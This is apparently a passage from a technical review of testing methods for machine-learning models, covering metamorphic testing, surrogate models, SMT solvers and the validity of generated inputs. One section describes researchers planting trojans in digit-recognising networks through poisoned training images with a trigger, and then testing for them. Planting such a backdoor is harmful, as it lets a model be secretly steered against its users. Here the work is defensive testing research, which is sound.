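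*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) presents NOMOS, a tool that tests properties directly. The user writes conditions on the inputs, Python code that runs the model, and a condition on the outputs. NOMOS turns these into a test program that takes an existing input, changes it in a prescribed way, runs the model on both versions and compares the outputs. This is called *metamorphic testing*. In one example, NOMOS takes a criminal defendant's record, adds between one and ten felonies, and checks that the predicted risk of reoffending does not fall.

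NOMOS only has to run the code, so it can test properties that cannot be encoded for a solver. Christakis and colleagues check that a network that recognises a blurred digit also recognises the sharp original, and that a hotel review does not come out as more positive when they add complaints from another review. They also test a program that lands a simulated spacecraft, which should win at least as many of ten games when the ground is lower and it has more time to land. A single test requires 20 complete games, and the program makes many decisions in each.

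They wrote 30 properties and ran 5,000 tests for each, repeating everything with ten random seeds. At least one model violated 24 of the properties. The results for the neural networks and the landing program were:

| Model | Properties violated | Mean number of distinct failing tests | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | 7 of 12 | 960.0 | 1.6% |
| German Credit | 6 of 10 | 295.2 | 0.6% |
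| Handwritten digits | 1 of 1 | 22.4 | 0.4% |
| Spoken commands | 1 of 1 | 14.2 | 0.3% |
| Hotel reviews | 4 of 4 | 3,288.0 | 16% |
| Spacecraft landing | 2 of 2 | 3,459.0 | 35% |

All these shares are above 0.2%, so on average a surrogate trained on 1,000 runs would not have been worth training, though it could have been for some individual properties. On the reoffending network, the mean number of distinct failing tests ranged from about 620 for one property to 0.5 for another. At a rate of 0.5 in 5,000, someone who ran only 1,000 tests would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding a violation.

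NOMOS doesn't learn from earlier outputs, and it starts only from the inputs it is given. For every model except the landing program, these came from the test set, which keeps them realistic. But NOMOS will miss a violation that occurs only far from them. Finding no violations is ambiguous here too. For four of the six properties that no model violated, Christakis and colleagues attribute the result to features that almost never affect the models' answers.

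They also tried using the failing tests to improve the landing program. They trained ten programs in the normal way and ten by sometimes starting from situations where an earlier version had failed. When they compared the versions with the fewest failures, the second method did better in eight of ten pairs and equally well in the other two. So finding many failures can be useful even when the first one shows that the model lacks the property.

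### Skipping unnecessary runs

Direct testing takes a lot of computation, mainly because it runs the model thousands of times. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) introduces LAZ, an extension of NOMOS that skips a run if its output can no longer change the result of the test.

In the blurred-digit example, a test can fail only if the network gets the sharp image wrong, so LAZ skips the blurred image when the network gets the sharp one right. In the landing example, suppose the program has won six of eight games on the original ground and two of seven on the easier one. With three games left on the easier ground, it can win at most five there, so the test has already failed and LAZ skips the remaining five games.

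LAZ works this out by calculating the range of values each output could still take, a form of *abstract interpretation*. It also tries different orders of the runs during the first 10% of the tests and keeps the fastest order.

Isychev and colleagues compared LAZ with NOMOS on 32 properties, with 1,000 tests each and five random seeds. LAZ found the same number of violations and was faster for 31 of the properties, with a median gain of 33% in tests per second. It skipped 47% of the runs for handwritten digits, close to the maximum of 50% for a test with two runs. It skipped 16% for the landing program and only 4% for a simulated walking robot.

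How much LAZ saves depends on the form of the property. If the property is that a loan must not shrink when income rises, and the applicant with the lower income gets no loan, LAZ can skip the second run. But the fairness property $M(x) = M(y)$ always needs both outputs, so LAZ cannot skip either run.

### The missing comparison

No later study seems to have compared MLCheck head-to-head with other testers. Christakis and colleagues call Sharma and Wehrheim's monotonicity tester the most relevant earlier work, but they did not compare it with NOMOS. Isychev and colleagues compare LAZ only with NOMOS and with variants of LAZ. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2024) also use decision trees as surrogates in *Approximation-guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis*, but they compare their method with ExpGA, a different black-box tester.

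The published figures for MLCheck and NOMOS cannot be compared directly. Both tools have been used on German Credit, but MLCheck tested whether sex affects the decision, while NOMOS tested rules such as "a better credit history should not reduce the chance of a loan". A fair comparison would give both tools the same models, properties and number of runs, including the runs used to train the surrogate.

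MLCheck's lead over SG and AEQUITAS has also become less informative, because newer tools beat both by wide margins. *MAFT* (2024) presents a fairness tester for neural networks that uses only the network's outputs to estimate how to change an input. The tester was nearly 15 times as effective as AEQUITAS and about 33 times as efficient as SG.

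## Why an encodable surrogate can yield ineffective tests

Even without a comparison between MLCheck and newer testers, several researchers have argued that solver-based testing has an inherent weakness, because a surrogate simple enough for the solver may be a poor copy of the model under test.

### The charge and the evidence for it

Walkinshaw and Fraser made this argument in 2016 about learning-based testing in general. Testers must be able to derive new inputs from the surrogate, so researchers had mostly used state machines, decision trees and invariants (conditions that held in every observed run). This excluded support vector machines, neural networks and genetic programming, which evolves small programs until their outputs match the data. Any of these might have produced a more accurate model.

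Part of the argument is out of date. Sharma and colleagues have since used small neural networks as surrogates. A support vector machine with a linear kernel is also easier to encode than most trees, because it only compares a weighted sum with a threshold. Solvers still cannot handle large models, such as deep networks with thousands of units, in practical time.

Rahman and Eisty go further in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, writing that the need for an encodable surrogate "often leads to ineffective or invalid test cases". They also argue that complex surrogates take a lot of computation to encode, that the solver adds more, and that a decision tree or basic neural network may not capture the behaviour of the model under test. Their last objection is that encoding prevents testers from combining the surrogate with other ways of generating tests. This is hard to accept, since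 a tester can give a small network to a solver and also search the same network by another method.

They cite no study for the word "often" and don't define "ineffective" or "invalid". They compare their own method, which uses no solver, with eight other ways of ranking ready-made adversarial images (images altered slightly to mislead a network) and with random selection. None of these is a solver-based tester. Walkinshaw and Fraser don't include one either. They compare their method only with random and adaptive random testing, on eight units from two Java libraries. Both papers give reasons to expect a weakness that neither measures.

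The reasoning also conflates several problems. A surrogate can violate the property on inputs where the model under test does not, which produces spurious candidates, or satisfy it where the model violates it, which causes the solver to miss real violations. The solver can also return many near-duplicates of the same violation. A better surrogate would help with the first two problems but do little about the near-duplicates.

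### Spurious candidates despite high fidelity

Suppose that a property concerns single inputs and that the model under test breaks it on 0.1% of them. The surrogate reproduces half of these violations. It also wrongly breaks the property on another 1% of inputs, and it agrees with the model everywhere else:

| Share of all inputs | Model under test | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | breaks the property | breaks the property |
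| 0.05% | breaks the property | satisfies it |
| 1% | satisfies it | breaks the property |
| 98.9% | satisfies it | satisfies it |

The surrogate's fidelity is 98.95%, which sounds excellent. But the solver returns only inputs on which the surrogate breaks the property, and these make up 1.05% of the total. If it drew evenly from them, the chance that a candidate is real would be

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 1} \approx 4.8\% .$$

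About 20 out of 21 candidates would be spurious. Nearly all of the fidelity score comes from the 98.9% of inputs on which nothing goes wrong, and the solver never picks these. Random samples measure the surrogate's overall error rate, but the solver selects the inputs where those errors are concentrated.

More generally, let $p$ be the share of inputs on which the model breaks the property, $r$ the share of these violations that the surrogate reproduces, and $f$ the share of inputs on which the surrogate shows a false violation. A candidate drawn evenly is then real with probability

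$$\frac{rp}{rp + f} .$$

If violations become rarer while $f$ stays the same, this probability falls almost in proportion. If one input in a million were a violation, and $r$ and $f$ were unchanged, only about one candidate in 20,000 would be real.

That is still about 50 times better than random testing, which would need a million inputs on average. Using 1,000 runs to train the surrogate would bring the total to only around 21,000. In the first example, the surrogate needs 1,000 runs for training and about 21 for candidates, while random testing needs about 1,000, so the surrogate saves no runs. Therefore, even when almost all candidates are spurious, a tester using a surrogate can need far fewer runs than random testing, as long as violations are rare enough.

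A real solver often returns values at the surrogate's boundaries instead of drawing evenly. Small errors in the surrogate matter most there, so the true share of real candidates could be well below 5%. Spurious candidates were common in Sharma and Wehrheim's experiments, where three out of four candidates failed even at the best detection rate for weak monotonicity.

### Violations that the surrogate misses

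A second surrogate could satisfy the property everywhere and otherwise agree with the model. It would be wrong only on the 0.1% of inputs with real violations, so its fidelity would be 99.9%. A tester who chose by fidelity would prefer it to the surrogate in the table, but the solver would then find no violations. With the surrogate in the table, despite its lower fidelity, one in 21 candidates is a real violation.

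Ordinary training can easily produce the second kind of surrogate. If violations fill 0.1% of the inputs, a random training set of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of them. If it contains one, many learning algorithms will treat it as noise, since ignoring a single example barely lowers accuracy and makes the surrogate simpler.

The solver-based tester found violations in two LightGBM models where both random methods found none, probably because the surrogate tree's mistakes helped. A crude tree has false violations near the model's decision boundaries, and the real violations are likely to be near those boundaries too. Each false candidate gives the tree another training example from this region, and after enough retraining a candidate turns out to be real. If the surrogate has no violations, the solver finds no candidates and this process can't start.

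Rarity doesn't explain all the misses, though. In the nine ERA and ESL models where only a random method succeeded, violations were common enough to turn up among about 1,000 pairs. A large input space doesn't explain these misses either, since both data sets have only four features. These models are the study's clearest evidence that testing with a decision tree can miss violations that are easy to find without one.

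Experiments with automata are more encouraging. Pellen and colleagues found most of the violations in their industrial benchmark even with incomplete automata, and they found the approach far more effective than existing model-based testing algorithms at finding deep bugs. But these systems are state machines, so each round of learning can bring the automaton closer to an exact copy. There may be no tree that exactly copies a neural network.

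### Near-duplicates

Even a perfect surrogate does not prevent near-duplicate tests, because they come from how the tester queries the solver for more solutions. Sharma and Wehrheim note that excluding only the previous values leaves a large part of the tree's paths unexplored.

Near-duplicates also make spurious candidates more costly. If 50 candidates were drawn independently from the surrogate's violations in the first example, the chance that at least one is real would be

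$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{1.05}\right)^{50} \approx 91\% .$$

If all 50 are slight variations of the first, they will mostly be real together or spurious together, and the chance stays near 5%.

Walkinshaw and Fraser also object that standard algorithms for generating tests from a model ignore the tests from earlier rounds, so they can produce very large test sets in which most tests only confirm what the surrogate already predicts. This applies less directly when a solver searches for violations, because each candidate yields either a fault or a training example, but the solver still wastes tests when it keeps returning copies of a known fault.

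### The trojan experiment

Sharma and colleagues provide the best direct evidence on how the choice of surrogate affects the tests, from an experiment that varied only the surrogate. They planted trojans in digit-recognising networks of two sizes by adding 1,000 or 10,000 poisoned examples to the training data. Each example was a 10-by-10-pixel image that contained the trigger and was labelled with the attacker's target digit.

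A violation here is a triggered image that the network does not classify as the target class, which is good for the network's user. A clean network would violate the property on a great many images, so a tester who finds no violation has reason to suspect a trojan. A surrogate that misses violations makes the attack look more reliable than it is.

The tester must already know the trigger and the target digit. The experiment shows how well MLCheck tests for a suspected trojan, but it does not address the harder problem of discovering an unknown one.

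Training on 10,000 poisoned examples should teach the network the trojan more thoroughly and leave fewer escapes to find. Over 20 runs in each setting, the methods did as follows:

| Method | 1,000 poisoned examples | 10,000 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| MLCheck with a decision tree | violations in at most 20% of runs | none |
| MLCheck with a small neural network | violations in every run | violations in every run |
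| Adaptive random testing | often better than the tree | none |
| Property-based testing | stopped with an error | stopped with an error |

The property-based tester's error is not evidence against random testing, because the tool draws whole images at random and discards those without the prescribed trigger, which is almost all of them. A user could avoid this with a generator that sets the trigger pixels and randomises the rest. Adaptive random testing is the more informative baseline. It failed with 10,000 poisoned examples, which suggests that escapes are very rare among random images that contain the trigger.

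The decision tree did produce ineffective tests. At best it led to a violation in four of 20 runs, and it often did worse than a random method that needs no surrogate. But the small network, which was also encodable, succeeded every time. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than Rahman and Eisty's: an unsuitable surrogate can make the tests ineffective, but the need to encode the surrogate does not necessarily make them so.

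### Why the tree failed and the network did not

Without fidelity figures for the two surrogates, the cause of the difference is uncertain. A simplified example suggests one likely cause.

Suppose the trigger takes up four of the 100 pixels, and each of the other 96 has a brightness between 0 and 1. The network assigns a triggered image to a class other than the target only if these 96 values add up to more than 60. In a random image, their sum averages 48, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so this happens for roughly one image in 100,000. Random testing with 1,000 images would almost certainly fail to find one.

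A path through a decision tree with ten splits can restrict at most ten pixels. Even if the solver set all ten to full brightness and the remaining 86 were random, the sum would average only 53, and about one image in 200 would escape. The tree improves the odds a great deal, but most of its candidates are still spurious because the answer depends on pixels that the path does not restrict.

In a small neural network, each unit in the first hidden layer can use all 100 pixels. If the surrogate has learned that brighter pixels push the answer away from the target digit, the solver can brighten all 96 at once and reach a sum far above 60. This can happen even if no training image is that bright, because a ReLU network continues its linear trends beyond the training data. A tree, by contrast, gives the same answer throughout each outermost box, however far the input is from the training data.

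This extrapolation can also mislead. If the real network behaves differently on very bright images, the surrogate's trend is wrong there and the candidates are spurious. In the trojan experiment, extrapolation evidently worked often enough for every run to succeed.

The fairness results described earlier fit this explanation. MLCheck found many more unfair pairs in the naive Bayes models with the network surrogate than with the tree surrogate. A naive Bayes classifier adds up a contribution from every feature, which a network can approximate with its weighted sums much more easily than a tree can by splitting on one feature at a time.

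But trees are sometimes good enough even for neural networks. In the experiment on relationships between concepts, MLCheck with a tree surrogate usually found violations in two networks with 50 inputs, while property-based testing never found any. The number of inputs alone therefore doesn't determine which surrogate works. The number of features that have to change together to produce a violation probably matters more.

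The tree remains a sensible default because the solver can search it quickly. If the tree yields nothing, the tester can train a small network on the same examples without further runs of the model under test. Candidates from both surrogates can then go through the same check.

### What checking can and cannot fix

Running every candidate on the model under test keeps spurious ones out of the final test suite, but in the first example it takes about 21 runs to find each real violation. That many runs is trivial for a loan classifier but matters more if each run is a long simulation or the model's owner charges for each answer.

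The check works only if the property comes from somewhere other than the surrogate. *Property-based Testing for Machine Learning Models* (Durelli, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) uses a decision tree differently, as the source of the properties. The tree is built from the training data, and each leaf becomes a property requiring the model under test to assign the leaf's class to any input that reaches it. For a data set of irises, one property is that the model should answer "versicolor" for flowers with petals up to 4.95 cm long and between 0.80 and 1.65 cm wide. The tool then generates 100 random inputs for each leaf without a solver.

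Durelli and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour classifiers on 21 data sets, with an average of about 61,000 generated inputs per data set. The classifiers scored lower on these inputs than on real examples held back from training, and the researchers conclude that their tests are more effective. However, the expected answers come from the surrogate tree, which may be wrong. If the tree mislabels a region that the classifier labels correctly, every test there counts as a failure of the classifier. A less accurate tree could therefore appear to produce more effective tests. Running the classifier can show only that it disagrees with the tree, and someone would need the correct labels to tell which is wrong.

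Sharma and colleagues avoid this problem because the user states the property independently. The model's outputs are then enough to show that it treats two otherwise identical applicants differently, whatever the surrogate predicted.

How quickly retraining removes false violations depends on where they lie. If the false violations in the first example all lie in one box of a tree, one new training point may remove most of them, but if they lie in 50 separate boxes, the tester may need 50 rounds. In either case, retraining does little to recover the violations that the surrogate misses.

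### Surrogates of the same kind as the model

Another reply to this criticism is that a small neural network can be encodable and still resemble a large one in structure, with slanted decision boundaries that depend on many features. The trojan experiment supports this for networks with 100 inputs.

If the tester knows the weights, the resemblance can be even closer. In *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025) make a surrogate by *pruning* the original network (removing some of its connections or units). They then search the pruned copy with an optimisation solver and run each solution on the original network. This is the same loop of searching and checking, although the solver is not an SMT solver and the original network is not a black box.

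The experiments tested the idea on small networks that classify images of digits and clothes, with two or four hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. In each of 160 problems, the solver had to change an image slightly so that a chosen wrong class scored higher than the right one. The experiments compared searching the original network directly with searching 40 pruned versions. These versions differed in how much was removed (30% to 95%), how the parts to remove were chosen, and whether the network was retrained afterwards. Each search was limited to 300 seconds.

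The best results came from removing the individual weights closest to zero. Within the time limit, searching the pruned copy led to better solutions for the original network than searching the original directly. The researchers were surprised that this worked especially well when they skipped the usual retraining after pruning, even though skipping it left the copy less accurate.

Retraining adjusts the copy's remaining weights to restore its accuracy on ordinary images. This probably makes the copy behave less like the original on the unusual images that a solver looks for, whereas without retraining the remaining weights stay as they were. A simpler model may well be less accurate on typical inputs, but Pham and colleagues show that it can still be better for finding violations. This weakens a central step in the argument against encodable surrogates.

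A tester can rule out surrogate errors if the set of possible inputs is small enough to check completely. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes such a method for circuits, which are parts of a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that perform a particular task. When a circuit is too hard to encode, the method replaces it with an encodable surrogate and compares their decisions on every input in a finite set. If they always agree, a solver's proof about the surrogate's decisions also holds for the circuit on that set. The method can help explain how a circuit works, but it does little to help a tester find violations, because someone who has already run the model on every input can check the property on the recorded answers.

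### Narrowing the search before testing the original

A tester can also use the surrogate to choose a region and then sample individual inputs from it. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2021) do this in *Tree Ensemble Property Verification from A Testing Perspective* for random forests, in which many decision trees vote on the answer. They first tried to check forests exactly by combining the leaves of all the trees. Ten trees with 32 leaves each have $32^{10}$ combinations, about $10^{15}$, so the exact method could handle only very small forests.

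The tool, TEPV, instead extracts a set of weighted rules from the forest, such as "if glucose is above 157.5, body mass index is above 27.9 and there were at most 9.5 pregnancies, vote positive". This *explanation model* is the surrogate. TEPV looks for groups of rules that can apply together and whose combined vote breaks the property. Each group defines a smaller region. TEPV draws 1,000 samples from that region and runs them on the original forest. A generative network trained to imitate the data produces the samples, and a filter keeps only those inside the region.

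In a case study on diabetes, a property supplied by a doctor required a positive diagnosis for patients within certain ranges. TEPV narrowed the range of body mass index from 26.94–60.39 to 27.9–28.9, along with the ranges for pregnancies, family history, glucose and age. The new limits on body mass index, pregnancies and family history alone shrink the search space about 180-fold. The tool then found a patient in this region whom the forest diagnosed as negative. In the explanation model, three rules with a total weight of 351 vote negative for this patient, and seven with a total weight of 295 vote positive.

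Sampling a region makes spurious candidates less of a problem. If 5% of a region consists of real violations, a single solver-generated point has a 5% chance of being one, but 1,000 independent samples will almost certainly include some. The samples also vary more than the nearly identical points a solver produces. However, each region can require up to 1,000 runs, and the method still misses violations in regions where the explanation model satisfies the property.

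Wang and colleagues tested forests of 100 trees on three data sets, with 100 random properties for each:

| Data set | Fidelity of the explanation model | Properties with a confirmed violation | Mean time to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 93% | 75 | 388 seconds |
| JM1 (software defects) | 92% | 60 | 354 seconds |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 88% | 58 | 524 seconds |

The fidelity figures are probably a little high, because Wang and colleagues tuned the explanation model on the test set they used to measure its fidelity. It is also unclear how hard the task was, because each property required a randomly chosen class throughout a randomly chosen region, and many such properties are easy to violate. Wang and colleagues did not compare TEPV with sampling directly from the region named in the property, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanation model contributed.

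TEPV shows that a surrogate with a fidelity of about 90% can lead to real violations in forests far too large for the exact method. A real violation can still be a poor test if the input is unlikely, like the patient in the case study who is 21 years old and has been pregnant eight times.

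## Why solver-generated inputs can be invalid

TEPV took that patient, who is unlikely but possible, from a generative network trained to imitate real patients. An SMT solver has no model of real patients and returns any values that satisfy the formula, even if they break rules that nobody wrote down because they seemed obvious.

### What the formula leaves out

Suppose a surrogate tree decides on loans from age, years of work and sex. It treats men and women alike except among applicants under 25 with at least 20 years of work, where it grants loans only to men. The fairness formula has solutions only in this region, so the solver might return a man and a woman who are both 19 with 25 years of work. If the network under test also treats them differently, the pair becomes a confirmed test even though neither person could exist.

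The surrogate learns mostly from random inputs, which include many impossible applicants, such as someone who started work before birth. The network under test probably learned from real people, so its training didn't determine how it should classify impossible ones. Its outputs for them are more or less arbitrary, which makes violations more likely. A search for violations may therefore lead the tester towards invalid inputs.

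A formula can leave out several kinds of rule:

| Missing rule | What the solver may return | Constraint that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an age of −3 or 400 | $18 \leq \mathit{age} \leq 100$ |
| Whole numbers | 1.5 children | make $\mathit{children}$ an integer variable |
| Categories | someone who both rents and owns their home | $\mathit{rents} + \mathit{owns} + \mathit{other} = 1$, each 0 or 1 |
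| Relation between features | 25 years of work at age 19 | $\mathit{work} \leq \mathit{age} - 15$ |

The third row arises because many learning programs store a category as one column per option, with a 1 for the option that applies and a 0 for the others. The solver treats the three columns as unrelated numbers.

These constraints are all linear and short, so they are easy to encode. The tester has to add them for both applicants in a pair. The constraints also have to cover features that the surrogate does not use, because filling these in at random after the solver has finished can create an impossible person.

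### An image that is not a digit

In the trojan experiment by Sharma and colleagues, the property fixes only the trigger pixels. One of their example triggers covers two of the image's 100 pixels and another covers seven, leaving 98 or 93 free. The formula doesn't require these to form a digit, so the solver could return scattered black and white pixels.

Such a scatter violates the property as written, which covers every possible image. But an attacker wants the network to misread real digits. If the network assigns a meaningless pattern to a class other than the target, that is weak evidence about whether the trigger would work on a handwritten 7. The small network surrogate led to a violation in every run of that experiment, but this success rate alone doesn't show that the attack would ever fail on a recognisable digit.

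No short formula describes what a 7 looks like. A tester could train a second network to recognise plausible digits and encode it too, but the solver would then have to handle its units as well as the surrogate's. Many such networks compress an image, reconstruct it and measure the error. If they square the difference at each pixel, the formula is no longer linear. The need for an encodable formula therefore limits which invalid images the tester can rule out.

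A generative model can partly avoid the problem by restricting the search to images it can produce. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes one such method, by Toledo and colleagues, which uses a model of the environment to focus neural network verification on meaningful inputs.

### When the property causes the problem

Some invalid tests come from the property being tested, so random testers can generate them too. The Adult census records include a column for family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife". The fairness property compares two people who differ only in sex, so a man recorded as "husband" is paired with a woman also recorded as "husband".

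The problem is worse if age is the sensitive feature, as in some of the tests in *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023). A real applicant aged 45 with 25 years of work can turn into one aged 19 with the same work history. Adding $\mathit{work} \leq \mathit{age} - 15$ for both applicants removes this pair, but it also restricts the comparison to ages that fit the person's work history. Years of work could instead change with age, but then the property no longer isolates the effect of age.

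### How often generated tests are invalid

In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) ran three test generators on eight networks that read handwritten digits or house numbers. To judge validity, they trained a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, on the same images as the networks under test. They counted a test as invalid if its reconstruction probability fell below the cut-off that best separated digits from unrelated pictures, such as photographs of clothes.

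Dola and colleagues found that, on average, 42% of the tests from three generators were invalid. DeepConcolic is the closest of the three to solver-based testing because it combines symbolic execution with ordinary runs of the network, and all of its tests were invalid. This is weak evidence against solvers, though, because Dola and colleagues ran DeepConcolic in a mode that uses global optimisation and gave it a single starting image per run.

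The share of tests rejected as invalid also depends heavily on the model used to check them. DLFuzz, another of the generators, adds noise to existing images. The autoencoder rejected fewer than 1% of DLFuzz's tests for one of the digit networks, while PixelCNN++, a different generative model, rejected all of DLFuzz's tests for the digit networks.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked people to judge whether generated images were valid. They consider an input valid if a human expert can confidently assign it a label from the task. A picture of a car is therefore invalid for a network that classifies animals, but a strangely coloured dog can be valid without being realistic. They took 100 images from each generator for each digit task and 20 for a task with photographs. They showed each image to two of 220 online workers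 and discarded it if the two disagreed about its validity.

| Generator | What it changes | Valid: handwritten digits | Valid: house numbers | Valid: photographs | Original label kept: house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | pixels | 81% | 77% | 90% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | pixels | 100% | 96% | 100% | 50% |
| Sinvad | input to a generative model | 100% | 90% | 60% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | inner values of a generative model | 99% | 81% | 100% | 46% |
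| DeepJanus | a vector drawing of the digit | 100% | 61% | not tested | 9% |

Most of these generators produced some invalid images even though none of them uses an SMT solver, so avoiding the solver does not guarantee valid tests. DeepXplore can brighten an image until it is almost completely white, while Sinvad can combine realistic textures into an object that nobody recognises. Sinvad's 60% for photographs is only six images out of ten, because the workers disagreed about the other ten.

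The last column shows a separate problem, which is that a valid image may no longer match its original label. These tools start from an image with a known label, here a 5, and report a fault when the network predicts anything else. But if the image has turned into a 1, then "1" is the correct prediction. Among the valid house-number images, only 38% on average still showed the original digit. Fairness tests avoid this problem because they don't need a correct label.

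Riccio and Tonella also compared the workers' judgements with those of two automated validators, one of which is the method of Dola and colleagues. On average, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with the workers 78% of the time. But Dola and colleagues' validator accepted only 37% of DLFuzz's handwritten digits, although the workers recognised every digit on which they agreed with one another. Faint noise on a black background was enough for the validator to reject an image. The earlier figure of 42% invalid tests is therefore probably too high if "invalid" means that people cannot recognise the image.

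Both validators also accepted all 25 handwritten digits and photographs that the workers judged invalid. A nearly uniform white image, for example, may be accepted because it is easy to reconstruct. A tester who filters tests with such a validator could discard many useful tests and keep invalid ones.

Invalid tests can also make a test set look more thorough than it is. *Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's units that at least one test activates. For one network that classifies digits, Dola and colleagues found that 100 valid tests from DeepXplore covered 69% of the units, and adding 100 invalid ones raised coverage to 81%. Many testers rely on such measures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing.

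### Bounds and hand-written rules

The simplest remedy for tabular data is to limit each feature to its range in the training data. Sharma and colleagues describe MLCheck's bound_cex option as applying "further data-specific constraints" to the counterexamples, but they switched it off in their experiments. The unfair pairs they counted in the Adult and German Credit models may therefore include people who could not exist, so the comparison with SG and AEQUITAS doesn't show which tool found the most cases of unfair treatment among people who could.

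Bounds on each input exclude a 400-year-old applicant but not a 19-year-old with 25 years of work, because each value is plausible on its own. If ages in the data range from 18 to 75 and years of work from 0 to 50, the bounds allow $58 \times 51 = 2{,}958$ combinations of whole numbers, of which 1,128 (38%) break the rule $\mathit{work} \leq \mathit{age} - 15$.

A user of MLCheck can state this rule by adding one Assume call for each applicant, without writing a special generator, so the solver is an advantage for rules of this kind. But the user has to think of the rules in advance, which is difficult because any two features could have a relation that becomes obvious only after a test violates it.

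### Learning the constraints from examples

*Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (Naziri, Kim et al., 2026) presents Centaur, a tool that finds such rules automatically. Centaur tests functions in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the software libraries developers use to build neural networks. It does not test trained networks. Many of these functions accept only certain combinations of inputs. For example, a function that multiplies two tables of numbers entry by entry accepts two tables with 3 rows and 4 columns, but not a table with 3 rows and another with 2.

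For each function, Centaur works as follows:

1. A language model reads the documentation and some error messages and proposes rules in a fixed logical notation.
2. Centaur keeps a rule only if it holds for every input in a collection of valid examples, about 117 per function.
3. It removes each rule in turn, generates new inputs without it, and drops the rule for good if the share of valid inputs doesn't fall.
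4. Z3 finds values that satisfy the remaining rules. These describe a type of input, such as its dimensions and the range of its entries.
5. Centaur fills in the entries at random, so one solution yields many tests.

Centaur also tries to avoid near-duplicate solutions. Naziri and colleagues found that excluding earlier values was not enough, because Z3 still tended to return values close to the limits. Centaur therefore divides each variable's range into intervals and requires the next solution to fall in a randomly chosen one. The same constraint would work for ages and incomes.

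About 98% of Centaur's inputs for PyTorch and 99% of those for TensorFlow were valid, compared with an average of 13.9% for random inputs. The best competing tool reached 64% on PyTorch. So nearly all tests from an SMT solver can be valid if the formula contains the right rules. Naziri and colleagues reported 26 bugs, 18 of which developers had confirmed. However, Centaur did not execute significantly more of the libraries' code than two of the three competing tools, which suggests that a higher share of valid tests does not by itself make testing more thorough.

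"Valid" here means only that the function ran without raising an exception. This is easy to check, but a neural network doesn't raise an exception when its input describes an impossible applicant. A tester of a loan network could still use the first two steps, with the training data as the valid examples. If $\mathit{work} \leq \mathit{age} - 15$ holds for all 30,000 people in a data set, it is probably a real rule. The third step would need another way to check validity. Without one, the tester could keep rules that hold in the data only by accident. If nobody in the data is over 75, the rule "age is at most 75" passes the second step and excludes 80-year-old applicants from every test.

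### Learning which failures to ignore

A tester can also start from the failures and identify which ones come from invalid inputs. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) call these "spurious failures". They differ from spurious candidates because the system does fail the requirement.

One example is an aircraft autopilot that should reach a given altitude within 500 seconds. The testing method learned that the autopilot fails whenever, for the first 300 seconds, the pilot points the nose well down and gives the engine almost no boost. According to the aircraft's handbook, a climb requires the opposite, so these failures reveal no fault in the autopilot.

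Each simulation can take a long time, so the method trains several surrogates to predict how well the system will do on new inputs, and uses whichever is currently most accurate. It runs the real system when the prediction is too uncertain to show whether the test passes. A rule-learning algorithm then summarises the passing and failing inputs. The rules classified inputs with an average accuracy of 83%. Their precision was 72%, so more than a quarter of the inputs they marked as failing would pass.

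A rule that predicts failure perfectly may describe a serious fault rather than invalid inputs. If a loan network treats the sexes differently whenever income is above 60, the algorithm will learn that rule just as readily as one about applicants who started work before they were born. Jodat and colleagues therefore have a human expert check each rule, which is much less work than checking every failing test. The tester can then add the confirmed rules to the solver's formula. They tested the method on control systems and networks that carry internet traffic, so its accuracy on classifiers is unknown.

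### Searching a generative model

LIMI, a tool by Xiao and colleagues, uses a *generative adversarial network* instead of written rules. In this setup, a generator network turns lists of random numbers, called *latent vectors*, into artificial records, and a second network learns to tell these from real ones. The generator gradually learns to produce convincing records. LIMI then searches among latent vectors instead of among applicants.

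It first generates a million artificial applicants and runs the model under test on them. From the latent vectors that got a confident answer, it learns a flat boundary $w \cdot z + b = 0$ between "grant" and "refuse". This boundary is a very simple surrogate. With $w$ scaled to length 1, LIMI moves each latent vector $z$ straight onto the boundary in one step:

$$z_0 = z - (w \cdot z + b)\,w .$$

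The boundary is only approximate, so LIMI also tries a point a short distance away on each side. The generator turns all three points into applicants. LIMI then changes each applicant's sensitive feature and checks whether the model's decision changes. It tests applicants near the boundary because a small change is most likely to alter the decision there.

Xiao and colleagues scored how closely the unfair cases each tool found resemble the original data, using the distribution of each feature and the relations between pairs of features. On neural networks, LIMI scored above 80% in every setting. SG, which uses a solver, averaged 49%, and AEQUITAS, which does not, averaged 58%. Xiao and colleagues suspect that randomness in SG and AEQUITAS caused their lower scores, so the gap is not clear evidence against solvers.

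The score describes a whole set of applicants and doesn't measure how many of them could exist. A set of real people who are all 70 would score poorly for age, and a set with a few impossible people could score well. LIMI also changes the sensitive feature after the generator has finished, so it can still produce an applicant recorded as both female and a husband.

LIMI needs the training data, or similar data, to train its generator. It also runs the model a million times before testing begins, a thousand times the limit that Sharma and colleagues set for MLCheck. That many runs is practical for a loan classifier on the tester's own computer, but probably not for a slow simulation or a rented model.

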